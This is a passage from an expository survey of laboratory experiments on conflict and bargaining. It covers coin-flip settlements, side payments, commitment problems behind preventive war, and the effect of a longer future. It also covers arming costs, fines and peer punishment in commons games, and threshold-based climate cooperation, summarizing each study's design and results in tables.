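This exceeds 50 when r is above about 2.4. Rivals closer in strength than that should both agree to the flip, while a player with a bigger advantage should refuse it.

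The experiment had 180 participants and used advantages of 1.5 and 4. Players kept the same opponent for 15 rounds, then switched both opponents and roles. If both players agreed to settle by a coin flip, the result was binding. Otherwise, a contest followed. Two further versions had no coin flip.

| | Stronger player has 1.5 times the tickets | Stronger player has 4 times the tickets |
|---|---|---|
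| Contest's value to the stronger player, in theory | 36 | 64 |
| Contest's value to the weaker player, in theory | 16 | 4 |
| Stronger players who refused the flip | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker players who refused the flip | 13% | 6% |
| Rounds that ended in a contest | 40% | 63% |
| Joint earnings without a coin | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Joint earnings with a coin | 75.8 | 76.1 |

As predicted, the coin flip prevented more contests between similar rivals than between unequal ones, and the stronger player was usually the one who refused it. But theory wrongly predicted no contests in the first version and only contests in the second. Neither a dislike of inequality nor spite can explain both errors. A dislike of inequality would make stronger players accept the coin flip in both versions, and spite would make them refuse it in both.

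Low stakes are a better explanation. In theory, the wrong choice cost the stronger player only 14 francs in either version, while the weaker player earned 34 or 46 francs less from a contest than from a coin flip. In practice, players with four times the tickets earned about 55 francs a round when no flip was available, so they gave up only about 5 by agreeing to one. They refused more often as the rounds went on, which suggests that they gradually noticed the advantage of fighting.

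An even coin was also a poor deal for the stronger player, who could expect 64 francs from fighting in equilibrium but only 50 from the coin. Fighting would leave the weaker player with 4 francs and waste the other 32, so both would do better with a weighted coin that gave the stronger player between a 64% and a 96% chance of winning. The experiment did not include such a coin, so it shows that unequal rivals often reject equal terms but not whether they would accept unequal ones.

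### Why people refuse binding deals that would pay them

According to McBride and Skaperdas (2014), adversaries commonly fail to settle because they misjudge each other's strength or because nobody can enforce the contract. Neither reason applied to the binding offers in the 2013 payment experiment, because the players knew they were equally strong and the computer enforced the deal. Responders still refused offers that averaged 23.3 francs and then earned about 3.5 francs from the contest.

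Some responders may have refused payments because accepting would leave the prize to the proposer and deny them the pleasure of winning it. This motive could be strong enough to explain the refusals. If players spend 26.5 francs in a contest because that is their equilibrium amount, winning must be worth four times as much to them, or 106 francs, of which 60 is the prize money. Taking part in the contest is then worth 26.5 francs to each player, which is more than the average refused offer (23.3) and less than the average accepted one (27.7). However, this calculation attributes all overspending to the pleasure of winning, and mistakes probably account for some of it.

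Others may have found the offers unfair. The binding version resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. People in that game often reject low offers. A responder offered 23.3 francs knew that the proposer would keep 36.7 because of a role assigned by chance. Responders accepted 17% of offers up to 20 francs, 69% of those between 20 and 40, and all above 40.

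One result suggests that concern for fairness doesn't fully explain why players refuse offers. People who refuse unequal offers on principle should make generous ones themselves, but the players who refused most often as responders tended to offer less as proposers (a correlation of −0.38). Kimbrough and Sheremeta take this as a sign that some people simply prefer conflict.

Such people seem to be a minority. Weaker players rarely refused the coin flip, which treated both sides equally and still gave them a chance to win. The comparison tentatively suggests that a settlement fails less often when neither side has to concede the prize in advance, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and the flip was worth much more to the weaker player than fighting. Enforcement makes a deal reliable once both sides have accepted it, but does not make the terms acceptable to them.

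### Coin flips that nobody enforces

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015), the coin flip was not binding. The 198 participants played the running contest with the same partner for 30 rounds. After a flip, both players decided whether to accept the result, and they fought if either refused. The loser of a flip got nothing by accepting it and could expect 25 from a fight, so a selfish player who ignored the future would never accept a loss.

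In one of the three versions, players always saw a flip. In another, the flip took place only if both asked for it. The third had the same rule, but each player paid 5 francs once both had asked. The table covers rounds 5 to 29.

| | Flip imposed | Flip on request, free | Flip on request, costs 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
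| Rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average spending per player in a contest | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Average earnings per player | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Most losers honored the flip even though nothing forced them to. Repeated play is probably an important reason. Two players who always honor the coin expect 50 a round each, compared with 25 if they always fight. In a game with no fixed end, a loser who gives up 25 today to preserve this arrangement comes out ahead if

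50δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 25/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5

The players in this experiment knew that round 30 was the last, but many still cooperated, as in the ten-round game of Lacomba and colleagues. This experiment's results are hard to compare with those of the payment experiment, in which non-binding offers prevented only 14% of contests, because players here kept the same partner, while players in the payment experiment changed partners every round.

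The rules also helped because both players learned that a flip had been rejected before they chose how much to spend. The other player lost the expected prize but could still choose their spending in response. Under a pact to spend 5, a player who broke the deal could surprise a partner who was still spending 5.

Charging for the coin flip made the agreements more reliable. Losers accepted 78% of flips that both players had paid for, compared with about 60% otherwise. They honored free flips that players had chosen about as often as imposed ones, which counts against the idea that people respect a procedure more because they chose it. Kimbrough and colleagues think the payment works as a signal. A player who intends to reject any loss may as well ask for a free flip, so asking is cheap talk. A player who pays 5 francs probably expects to honor the result, and the partner can infer this.

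People who had paid might also have accepted the result to avoid feeling that they had wasted their money. The experiment can't rule this out, because players chose whether to pay. Fear of retaliation is a less likely reason for the difference, since winners whose partners rejected a flip did not spend more in the contest than those partners did.

The fee helped identify cooperative pairs, but it also discouraged many others from trying to settle. When the coin flip cost money, only 20% of rounds ended without a contest, half as many as when it was free on request. Some pairs settled more cheaply by spending very little in the contest. If both players spend 1 franc, each has an even chance of winning, and the pair spends 2 francs instead of the 10 it would pay for a coin flip. Five of the pairs that never flipped a coin in these rounds each earned a combined total of more than 90 francs a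 round, the most a pair could earn by always paying for the flip. This is partly why average earnings did not differ significantly between the three versions.

### Earned rights and payments to an attacker

Proposers in the 2013 payment experiment had not earned their role, and people might respect a claim more if its owner had earned it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2014), in *Why can't we be friends?*, tested this using non-binding offers, the same 60-franc prize and 72 new participants. In one version, proposers were chosen at random. In the other, the top half of scorers on a general-knowledge quiz earned the role. Players then kept their roles for all 30 rounds but changed partners each round.

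| | Role assigned by chance | Role earned in a quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, first ten rounds | 18.7 | 17.5 |
| Average offer, last ten rounds | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Contests avoided | 16% | 23% |
| Proposer's average spending in a contest | 23.3 | 26.9 |
| Proposer's average earnings | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Responder's average earnings | 15.2 | 16.5 |

Proposers who were assigned their role at random reduced their offers over time, which is consistent with their learning that generous offers lost them money. Proposers who had earned the role kept making offers, which explains much of the extra peace when roles were earned. There is only borderline evidence (p = 0.09) that responders were more likely to accept an offer of the same size from a proposer who had earned the role.

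When a responder took the money and fought anyway, proposers who had earned their role also spent more on the contest, at 28.2 francs compared with 20.9 for those who had not. This extra spending canceled out the savings from avoided contests, and joint earnings did not differ significantly. The experiment did not test binding settlements, so it doesn't show whether responders would refuse fewer enforceable offers from a proposer who had earned the role.

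Paying a rival is more dangerous for a player with weaker defenses. Reddmann (2024) studied this in *Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict*, using experiments at Leiden University with an attacker and a defender. Both could invest part of their money in the conflict, and an attacker who invested more than the defender took everything the defender had left. In some rounds, the defender could first give the attacker money. The attacker made no commitment in return and could use the money to pay for the attack.

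Defenders often gave attackers money. Both sides spent less on conflict when gifts were possible, but attackers gained most of the benefit. When a defender made a gift, the defender also spent significantly less on defense, while the attacker did not become significantly less aggressive. More attacks therefore succeeded, and the gap between the two players' earnings grew. Defenders chose when to give, so rounds with gifts may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that gifts did little to make attackers less aggressive and that giving money does not reduce a defender's need for protection.

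### Contracts that change the incentives

A contract can also leave both players free to arm but make restraint more profitable. For example, in the version of the running contest where each player chooses only 5 (restraint) or 25 (arming), each could sign a binding promise beforehand to pay the other t for choosing 5.

| A player's own choice and the rival's | Payoff without the contract | Payoff with the contract |
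|---|---|---|
| Restraint against restraint | 45 | 45 |
| Arming against restraint | 58.3 | 58.3 − t |
| Arming against arming | 25 | 25 |
| Restraint against arming | 11.7 | 11.7 + t |

When both hold back, the two payments cancel out. Once t exceeds 13.3, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In other prisoner's dilemmas, a player may lose more by holding back alone than they would gain by arming alone. A payment between those two amounts then creates a stag hunt. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a 2007 experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Qin in which players used such payments to turn prisoner's dilemmas into coordination games, which include the stag hunt.

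Such a contract needs someone to enforce the payments and verify who held back from arming, but nobody has to control the arming directly. Unlike a fine, the payment goes to the player who kept the agreement.

In the 2013 experiment, a responder who took a non-binding payment kept it even after fighting. Kimbrough and Sheremeta point out that if the payment went back into the prize whenever the responder fought, a non-binding deal would in theory work like a binding one. In the running example, a responder offered 26 could then either keep the 26 or fight for the full prize of 100. Fighting is worth 25, so the responder would no longer gain by taking the money and fighting. Kimbrough and Sheremeta did not test this rule, so their data don't show whether people would respond to it.

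Firms competing for a patent could use the same kinds of deals. One firm might pay another to abandon its research, so that they don't both pay for the same work. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that their non-binding version could represent illegal deals, which no court will enforce. Their results imply that such deals would sometimes hold anyway, which can harm consumers. In the United States, some makers of patented drugs have paid rivals to delay cheaper generic versions. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite an estimate by the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, that these deals delayed generics by an average of 17 months and cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. Laboratory contests have no consumers to harm, so everything the players save by settling is a gain.

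## Agreements when one side is gaining strength

The settlements in the last section covered one prize at a time, and neither player grew stronger while a deal was in force. In many races, though, the leader can see that it will not stay ahead. Suppose a firm leads today but knows that a rival's new laboratory will put that rival ahead within two years. The rival promises to share the market fairly once it leads. The leader has little reason to believe this, because by then the rival will be strong enough to keep nearly everything. The leader may do better to fight now, while it can still expect to win, even though both firms would earn more by sharing.

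The political scientist James Fearon set out this version of the commitment problem in 1995. It can lead to a preventive war, which a declining side may start even if nobody plans to attack it, to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Some German strategists before 1914, for example, considered attacking Russia before it became too strong. In the rocket game, by contrast, players struck because they feared that the other might strike first.

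### Why today's best offer can be too small

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022; journal version 2023), by the team that ran the rocket experiment, turns this argument into a short bargaining game. Each round has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. A "rising" player proposes a division, and a "declining" player either accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens. It ends the round, cancels any earlier division and gives the winner all 20 tokens. The declining player wins 80% of fights in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

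Fighting in the first stage is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, and fighting in the second is worth 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1. A declining player who has already accepted a token or more gains nothing by fighting in the second stage, so the rising player can then offer nothing. Any payment must come in the first stage, when there are only 10 tokens to give. That is less than the 11 tokens fighting is worth, so a declining player who cares only about expected earnings fights in the first stage.

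Both players would do better with a 12 to 8 division over the two stages than with a fight, which leaves the rising player with an average loss of 1 token. They could reach such a deal if the declining player's chance of winning stayed at 80%. The declining player could then still threaten a fight worth 11 tokens in the second stage, and the rising player would have to bring the declining player's total up to that amount. The change in strength removes this threat, so it can't enforce the rising player's promise.

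More generally, if p is the declining player's chance of winning now and c is the cost of fighting, no first-stage offer is large enough when

20p − c > 10

The limit of 10 matters as much as the change in strength, because a rising player who could borrow 2 tokens against the second stage could pay 12 in the first and avoid the fight. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to a standard model of bargaining and war. In that model, whether the declining side still has a reason to attack depends on the kind of power shift and on conditions in the debt market.

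Neither player in this game misjudges the other's strength, so private information can't explain the fighting. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek tested private information and the commitment problem separately in the laboratory. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

### Seven versions of one game

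Abbink and colleagues had 470 students in Nanjing play seven versions of their game for 20 rounds. Players changed partners every round and drew their roles at random, except in the version with fixed partners. The table shows how often declining players fought in the first stage and how many tokens each side earned per round.

| Version | Value of fighting first | Fought first | Fought first after an offer of 10 | Rising player's earnings | Declining player's earnings |
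|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | 56.6% | 46.8% | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Smaller shift in strength | 9 | 41.0% | 25.1% | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Binding second-stage offer | 11 | 44.3% | – | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Fixed partner and roles | 11 | 37.4% | 32.5% | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Chat before each round | 11 | 28.9% | 23.1% | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Fighting costs 9 each | 7 | 26.8% | 7.8% | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Fighting costs 1 each | 15 | 71.8% | 65.2% | 4.8 | 13.7 |

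Theory predicts that every declining player will fight first in four versions of the game: the baseline and the versions with a fixed partner, with chat and with cheap fighting. It predicts that none will in the other three. All six changes to the baseline significantly affected how often declining players fought, but none produced the predicted shift from always fighting to never fighting.

Rising players behaved much as the theory predicts. In the baseline they offered all 10 tokens in 54% of first stages, and their average offer in the second stage was less than half a token. Many declining players accepted 10 tokens anyway. Fighting was worth only 1 token more on average, about 3 US cents, and carried a 20% risk of losing 5 tokens. Ten tokens is also half of the total, which may have seemed fair.

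In the version with a smaller shift, the declining player won 70% of first-stage fights instead of 80%, which reduced the value of fighting to 9 tokens, an amount the rising player could match. The fighting rate after an offer of 10 fell by almost half. After offers below 9, which were too low in both versions, 69.3% of declining players fought in the baseline and 53.6% with the smaller shift, but this difference was not statistically significant. Fighting therefore fell most clearly when the rising player could and did offer enough, as the theory predicts.

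### Why binding offers did not end the fighting

Making the second-stage offer binding removes the commitment problem. The rising player announces both offers at the start and the computer carries out the second, so the declining player should accept any total of 11 or more. Declining players still fought 44.3% of the time.

Part of the reason is that many rising players offered too little. In 42.2% of cases the two offers totaled less than 11 tokens, and declining players fought after 59.8% of these. But they also fought after 31.8% of the offers that were large enough. That rate is close to the share of binding payments that responders refused in the 2013 payment experiment.

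Rising players gained nothing from being able to bind themselves. In theory, this ability should have raised their earnings from −1 to 9 tokens, but they earned 3.6, compared with 3.7 in the baseline. When they made a sufficient offer, they often gave more than the 11 tokens needed, so the declining players received the whole benefit.

### Chat, fixed partners and announced plans

Abbink and colleagues let each pair write to each other for two minutes before the round began. This chat reduced fighting by about half, although players could still break any promise. Fighting was also less common than with binding offers, but the binding version had no chat, so the two versions differed in more than one way. Binding offers might have reduced fighting more if players could have discussed what a fair total would be.

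In every version, the rising player also had to announce a planned offer for the second stage. When the plan was not binding, it had no detectable effect on the declining player's decision, even if the pair had chatted or were fixed partners. Abbink and colleagues conclude that chat's effect did not come from making players more confident that the plan would be carried out.

Another of their results complicates this conclusion. With chat, players often agreed on one of two equal divisions, either 10 tokens followed by none or 5 tokens in each stage. Declining players fought after 66.1% of first-stage offers of 5 in the baseline, but after only 31.2% with chat. Because fighting in the second stage is worth just 1, accepting 5 tokens makes little financial sense unless the player expects more to follow. Some players apparently trusted promises made in chat. A number entered in a required box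 may be less convincing, like the ready-made promises that failed to build trust in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. It may also have added no information once players had agreed on a division.

Players with fixed partners kept the same roles for all 20 rounds, so a declining player could punish a selfish second-stage offer by fighting in the next round. Repetition reduced fighting, but rising players still offered almost nothing in the second stage, when they were stronger.

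A first-stage fight in one round was also associated with a 37-percentage-point increase in the chance of another in the next. After allowing for this, the size of the offer no longer seemed to matter. Fights may have caused further fights, or some pairs may have been more combative throughout. The difference between the fixed-partner and chat versions was not statistically significant.

### Costly fights and cheap ones

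Raising the cost of fighting from 5 to 9 tokens each almost eliminated first-stage fights in the later rounds. An offer of 7 should have been enough to prevent a fight, but declining players often refused anything below 10, and rising players learned to offer 10. When fighting cost only 1 token, declining players fought after about two thirds of offers of 10, and smaller offers did not make them significantly more likely to fight. This suggests that the fairness of an equal division was not enough by itself to keep the peace.

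Fewer fights sometimes reduced waste only slightly. When fights were costly, the two players together earned 14.8 tokens a round, only slightly more than the 13.9 in the baseline. When fights were cheap, they earned 18.5, the most in any version, because even frequent fights destroyed little. Among the versions where fighting cost 5 tokens, players earned the most when they could chat, at 16.8 together.

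Abbink and colleagues point out that governments can most easily make war more costly by building more destructive weapons, which few people would regard as a way to achieve peace. The game leaves out the cost of those weapons, so players' earnings don't show whether such deterrence would be worth paying for.

### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

A longer future helps players keep a pact in the ongoing contest, but it can make this harder if it gives a rising player more time to exploit its strength, or if one victory settles all later rounds.

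Tingley (2011) tested the first possibility in *The Dark Side of the Future*, using Fearon's model. Two players divide a resource worth 1 point in every round. The rising player makes the offers and would win a fight with probability 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later round. Each player loses 0.2 points by fighting, and the winner keeps the whole resource for the rest of the game.

The most a rising player can offer in the first round is the whole resource. In later rounds, the declining player can expect no more than a fight would then be worth. If δ is the continuation probability, c is the cost of fighting, and p₁ and p₂ are the rising player's chances of winning before and after the shift, no first-round offer can prevent a fight when

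δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With Tingley's numbers, this happens once the continuation probability exceeds 0.5, as a calculation of the declining player's expected earnings shows.

| Continuation probability | Fighting at once | Accepting the whole resource in round 1 and a small share later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 2.13 | 1.56 |

A longer future raises both figures, but it adds more to the value of winning while winning is still likely. The rising player's best first-round offer stays at 1 point no matter how many rounds may follow.

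Tingley's experiment had 72 students, half of whom played with a continuation probability of 0.3 and half with 0.7. They played with every other person in their session once, then went through all the partners again. The difference was clearest in this second series:

| Share of first-round offers refused, second series | Continuation probability 0.3 | Continuation probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
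| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference in refusal rates is statistically borderline for all offers (p = 0.08) but much stronger for generous ones (p < 0.01). Low offers blur the overall comparison because players tended to refuse them whether the future was long or short. Offers in the short game averaged only 0.63, when in theory they needed to be at least 0.73, which helps explain why half of them failed. In the first series, the overall refusal rates were almost identical. Players apparently needed experience to see why a long future made fighting attractive, just as players of repeated prisoner's dilemmas needed it to see why a long future made cooperation attractive.

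A long future can increase conflict even when neither player is gaining strength. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas 2009; journal version 2014) studied equal rivals who could not agree to disarm. Each round had a prize of 100 points, and each player paid 30 for arms. If both chose to settle, they split the prize and earned 20 each in every round. If either chose to fight, both paid for arms in the first round, the fight destroyed another 30 points, and a coin flip decided the winner. The winner then received 100 points in every later round and no longer needed arms, while the loser received nothing.

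The players chose only once, at the start. A risk-neutral player should fight if the continuation probability is above one third. The experiment used 72 students and three probabilities:

| Continuation probability | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
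| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Far fewer pairs settled when there might be another round. Theory predicts fighting in both the 0.5 and 0.75 versions, and the small difference between them came from only one of the three sessions.

A coin flip decides the fight, so beforehand each player can expect half the prize in later rounds, as in a settlement. The advantage of fighting is that nobody has to buy arms afterwards, which saves each player 30 points a round. If the players could have agreed to stop arming, a settlement would have been worth 50 points each per round and fighting would never have been the better choice. A pact that divides the prize but leaves both sides armed can therefore become less attractive as players expect more future rounds, even though a pact to limit arms would become more valuable.

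The rules excluded such a pact and any strategy of keeping the peace until the other side broke it. McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that peaceful equilibria based on retaliation might exist in richer versions of the game. Their results show that a longer future does not always favor peace, but not which effect would be stronger when both are present. They also apply the argument to lawsuits, where a court victory can strengthen the winner's claim in later disputes, while an out-of-court settlement may leave both sides paying lawyers for years.

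### When heavier arms make fighting more destructive

McBride and Skaperdas fixed both the level of arms and the damage from a fight. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues let players choose how heavily to arm and tested what happens when more weapons cause more destruction. Two rivals competed for a prize of 100 in each round, and each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Each player bought up to five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and chose whether to cooperate or fight. If they cooperated, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms but paid for those arms in every round. If they fought, the winner took all that was left of the prize for the rest of the game, and both players paid for arms only once.

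In the "fixed damage" version, any fight permanently reduced the prize by 10. In the other version, a fight reduced the prize by 10 for every unit either player had bought. If both bought three units at a price of 10 each, cooperating was worth 80 to each player over an average game of four rounds. Fighting was worth 150 with fixed damage but only 50 when damage grew with arms.

The experiment had 108 participants, who played versions with cheap and expensive arms.

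| Damage from a fight | Price of a unit of arms | Average units bought | Players who chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with arms | 10 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| Grows with arms | 30 | 1.99 | 55% |
| Fixed | 10 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| Fixed | 30 | 2.65 | 70% |

Players fought about half as often when damage grew with cheap arms as when it was fixed. But fights were also more destructive when damage grew with arms, reducing the prize by about 61 at the average level of arms, compared with 10 when damage was fixed. The experiment had no version with fixed damage of 60, which would have shown whether the link to arms itself mattered or whether players were avoiding more destructive fights. The results therefore support the second explanation at least as well as the first.

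When larger arsenals made fights more destructive, raising the price of arms led players to buy fewer but increased fighting from 37.5% to 55%. Peace became more expensive to maintain because cooperating players paid for arms in every round, and the smaller arsenals made a fight less destructive. If both players held two units at a price of 30, each would lose 40 on average by cooperating and earn 60 by fighting.

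Another rule may have exaggerated the effect of price. Smith and colleagues told players that any loss in a game would count as zero, and about 30% of games with expensive arms produced a loss. Players facing a possible loss therefore had less to fear from gambling on a fight. The study found only borderline evidence that earlier losses affected later decisions (p = 0.07), but players could respond to the rule without an earlier loss.

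## Penalties and who applies them

A fine can make an agreement hold between rivals who will never meet again, if someone detects a breach and collects the money. Experimenters have left detection and collection to other players, to organizations that players vote to set up, and to the rules of the game.

### How large a fine must be

In the running contest, a player who breaks a pact to spend 5 earns 60.3 instead of 45, a gain of 15.3. If a breach leads to a fine F with probability q, a player who cares only about expected earnings will keep to the pact when

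qF ≥ 15.3

A fine of 15.3 is enough if inspectors detect every breach. If they detect one in four, the fine must be about 61. The table shows the fine each pact needs.

| Each agrees to spend | 100% detection | 50% detection | 25% detection | 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 5 | 15.3 | 31 | 61 | 153 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 14 | 27 | 68 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

A fine of 61 is slightly more than a cheater expects to earn from the contest, so a player with no other money may be unable to pay it. A rule that writes off losses, like the one in Smith and colleagues' experiment, would also weaken the fine. If players can pay at most 40, inspectors must detect at least 38% of breaches. A flat fine also gives a player who has already decided to break the pact no reason to break it only slightly.

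Fines must be larger to deter cheating if inspectors sometimes fine honest players by mistake. If this happens with probability e, cheating raises the chance of a fine from e to q, so the condition becomes (q − e)F ≥ 15.3. If q is 25% and e is 5%, the fine must be about 76, and honest players lose an average of 3.8 a round. They still earn about 41, well above the 25 they would earn without a pact. But if e is 15%, the fine must be about 153 and honest players lose an average of 23 a round, which leaves them worse off than if they had raced. Giving each fine to the other player would keep the money within the pair, but would also give both players a reason to make false accusations.

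Inspectors cost money too. The pact is worth 20 a round to each player, so enforcement is worthwhile only if it costs each player less than that in total, including mistaken fines.

### Fines that players apply to each other

Theory predicts that no player will pay to punish a cheater, because the punisher bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this in a race to draw on a shared resource, such as a fishing ground. In each round, players divided their tokens between the resource and an outside activity that paid 5 cents per token. The more tokens a group put into the resource, the less each token earned there, so players who took more reduced what the others earned.

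Ostrom (1998) summarized the results of this line of experiments in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. The table covers the version in which players had 25 tokens per round and a strong temptation to overuse the resource.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum return | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
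| Fine each other, without talking | 39% | gain wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
| Talk, and adopt a fining rule of their own | 93% | – |

In the version with repeated talk, players left their computers, sat facing each other and agreed on how much to take. They then made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. About 13% of choices broke the agreement. When the total was too high, players scolded the unknown culprit with remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough to make the culprit comply again. When players had only 10 tokens each and the temptation was weaker, talk raised returns from 37% of the maximum to nearly 100%, and only 19 of 368 choices exceeded the agreed amount.

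In the versions with fines, a player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Contrary to the theory, players often did so, especially when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to it. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but some players who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on light users, whom they suspected of having fined them. When players could fine each other but not talk, the group used the resource better, but the fees and fines cost as much as the group gained. One likely reason is that the players had no agreed limit, so a player who was fined could not tell how much restraint the others wanted.

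The advantage of combining fines with talk looks more certain in the table than it is. Players who could fine each other also saw what each person had taken, while players who could only talk saw just the total, so better monitoring may explain some of the difference between 85% and 62%. After subtracting the cost of punishment, the gap is only 7 points, and results varied considerably among the groups that could only talk.

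The figure of 93% comes from people who had already played the game and returned to decide on a joint plan, whether to allow fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted fines, of between 10 cents and $1, and 4% of their choices broke the agreement. The two groups that did not agree on fines earned 56% of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42%. Choosing the rule may have made people more willing to follow it. But groups whose members already trusted each other may have found it easier to agree on a rule, and six groups are too few to separate these explanations.

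Later experiments offer less support for fines, and make a much stronger case for letting players talk than for letting them fine each other. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on a study by researchers including Ostrom in which people collected tokens in a computerized world, and talking again worked better than penalties. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that fines did not improve cooperation or returns, whether or not players could also make informal agreements.

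### Organizations that bind only their members

A central organization can apply penalties without exposing any one player to revenge. However, it can often punish only those who agreed to join, and everybody else benefits from the members' restraint.

Suppose four players compete for the prize of 100. Without a pact, each spends 18.75 and expects to earn 6.25. If all four commit to spending 5, each earns 20. If only three commit, the outsider does best by spending about 23.7 and earns 37.5, while each member earns 7.9. The members still earn slightly more than without a pact, so selfish players should accept this arrangement, although each would rather be the outsider.

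In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied the same problem in a game about contributing to a joint project. Groups of four in Amsterdam played 20 rounds, and each player received 20 points per round. Each point contributed gave every player in the group 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in another. A selfish player would contribute nothing, although all four would do better if everyone contributed everything.

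Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organization that committed its members to contributing all 20 points. The willing players learned how many they were and then voted. The organization formed only if they all agreed, and its members shared a cost of 2 points. The payoffs in the table assume that outsiders contribute nothing. If no organization forms and nobody contributes, everyone earns 20 points.

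| Return to each player per point | Players willing to join | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Organization went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

Players usually refused to form an organization that left anyone outside, even when joining would have paid them more than having no organization. Of the organizations that formed, 83% included all four players in the low-return version and 68% in the high-return version. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness, since members of a smaller organization would have paid for an outsider to earn much more than they did. The responders who turned down binding side payments also gave up money rather than accept unequal terms.

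Refusing may also have been a good tactic. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, so three players who voted down a partial organization showed the fourth that nobody would be allowed to free-ride. Most players who volunteered expected everyone else to volunteer too, and full organizations became more common over time. In the last five rounds, players approved at least 90% of them in both versions. Because the groups stayed the same, the experiment can't distinguish refusals made as a tactic from those made out of fairness.

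In the low-return version, the chance to form an organization raised the share of possible gains that groups achieved from 25% to 51%. With the higher return, groups already did well without an organization, and the increase from 62% to 70% was not statistically significant. Failing to form an organization may even have lowered contributions in this version. Players who did not form one contributed 8.5 points each, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, although the evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.07).

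These results apply to small groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) ran the experiment with larger groups and found that organizations almost never formed among eight or twelve people. Individuals were less willing to commit, and those who were willing struggled to agree unanimously. This is partly because unanimity is less likely in a larger group even if each person is just as likely to vote yes. If each person independently votes yes with a 90% chance, a unanimous vote succeeds 66% of the time with four people, 43% with eight and 28% with twelve. A majority vote would be easier to win, but it would bind some people against their will.

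### When the danger itself is the penalty

Some groups face a penalty that nobody has to apply. If countries emit too much carbon dioxide, for example, they may all suffer a sudden change in climate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this threat makes people keep their promises.

In Magdeburg, 400 students each played once, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

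When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, the danger was an effective penalty. If the nine other players each give 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, a player who gives nothing gains €5.25 but triggers the €15 loss, and so does best by also giving 15. As in a stag hunt, players mainly needed reassurance that the others would contribute.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each chip within that range then lowered the risk by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to its giver. With the usual €0.05, an expensive chip returned €0.20 to the person who had paid €1 for it, though it was worth €2 to the group. The loss was as large as before, but one person's choice hardly affected its probability, so the game became a prisoner's dilemma.

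| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Average pledge per player | 14.7 chips | 15.8 chips |
| Average contribution per player | 15.1 chips | 7.7 chips |
| Players who gave less than they pledged | 2% | 82% |
| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than those who did, but gave about half as much. When players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. Two other groups that knew the threshold still failed, and in each of them a single player gave far less than promised.

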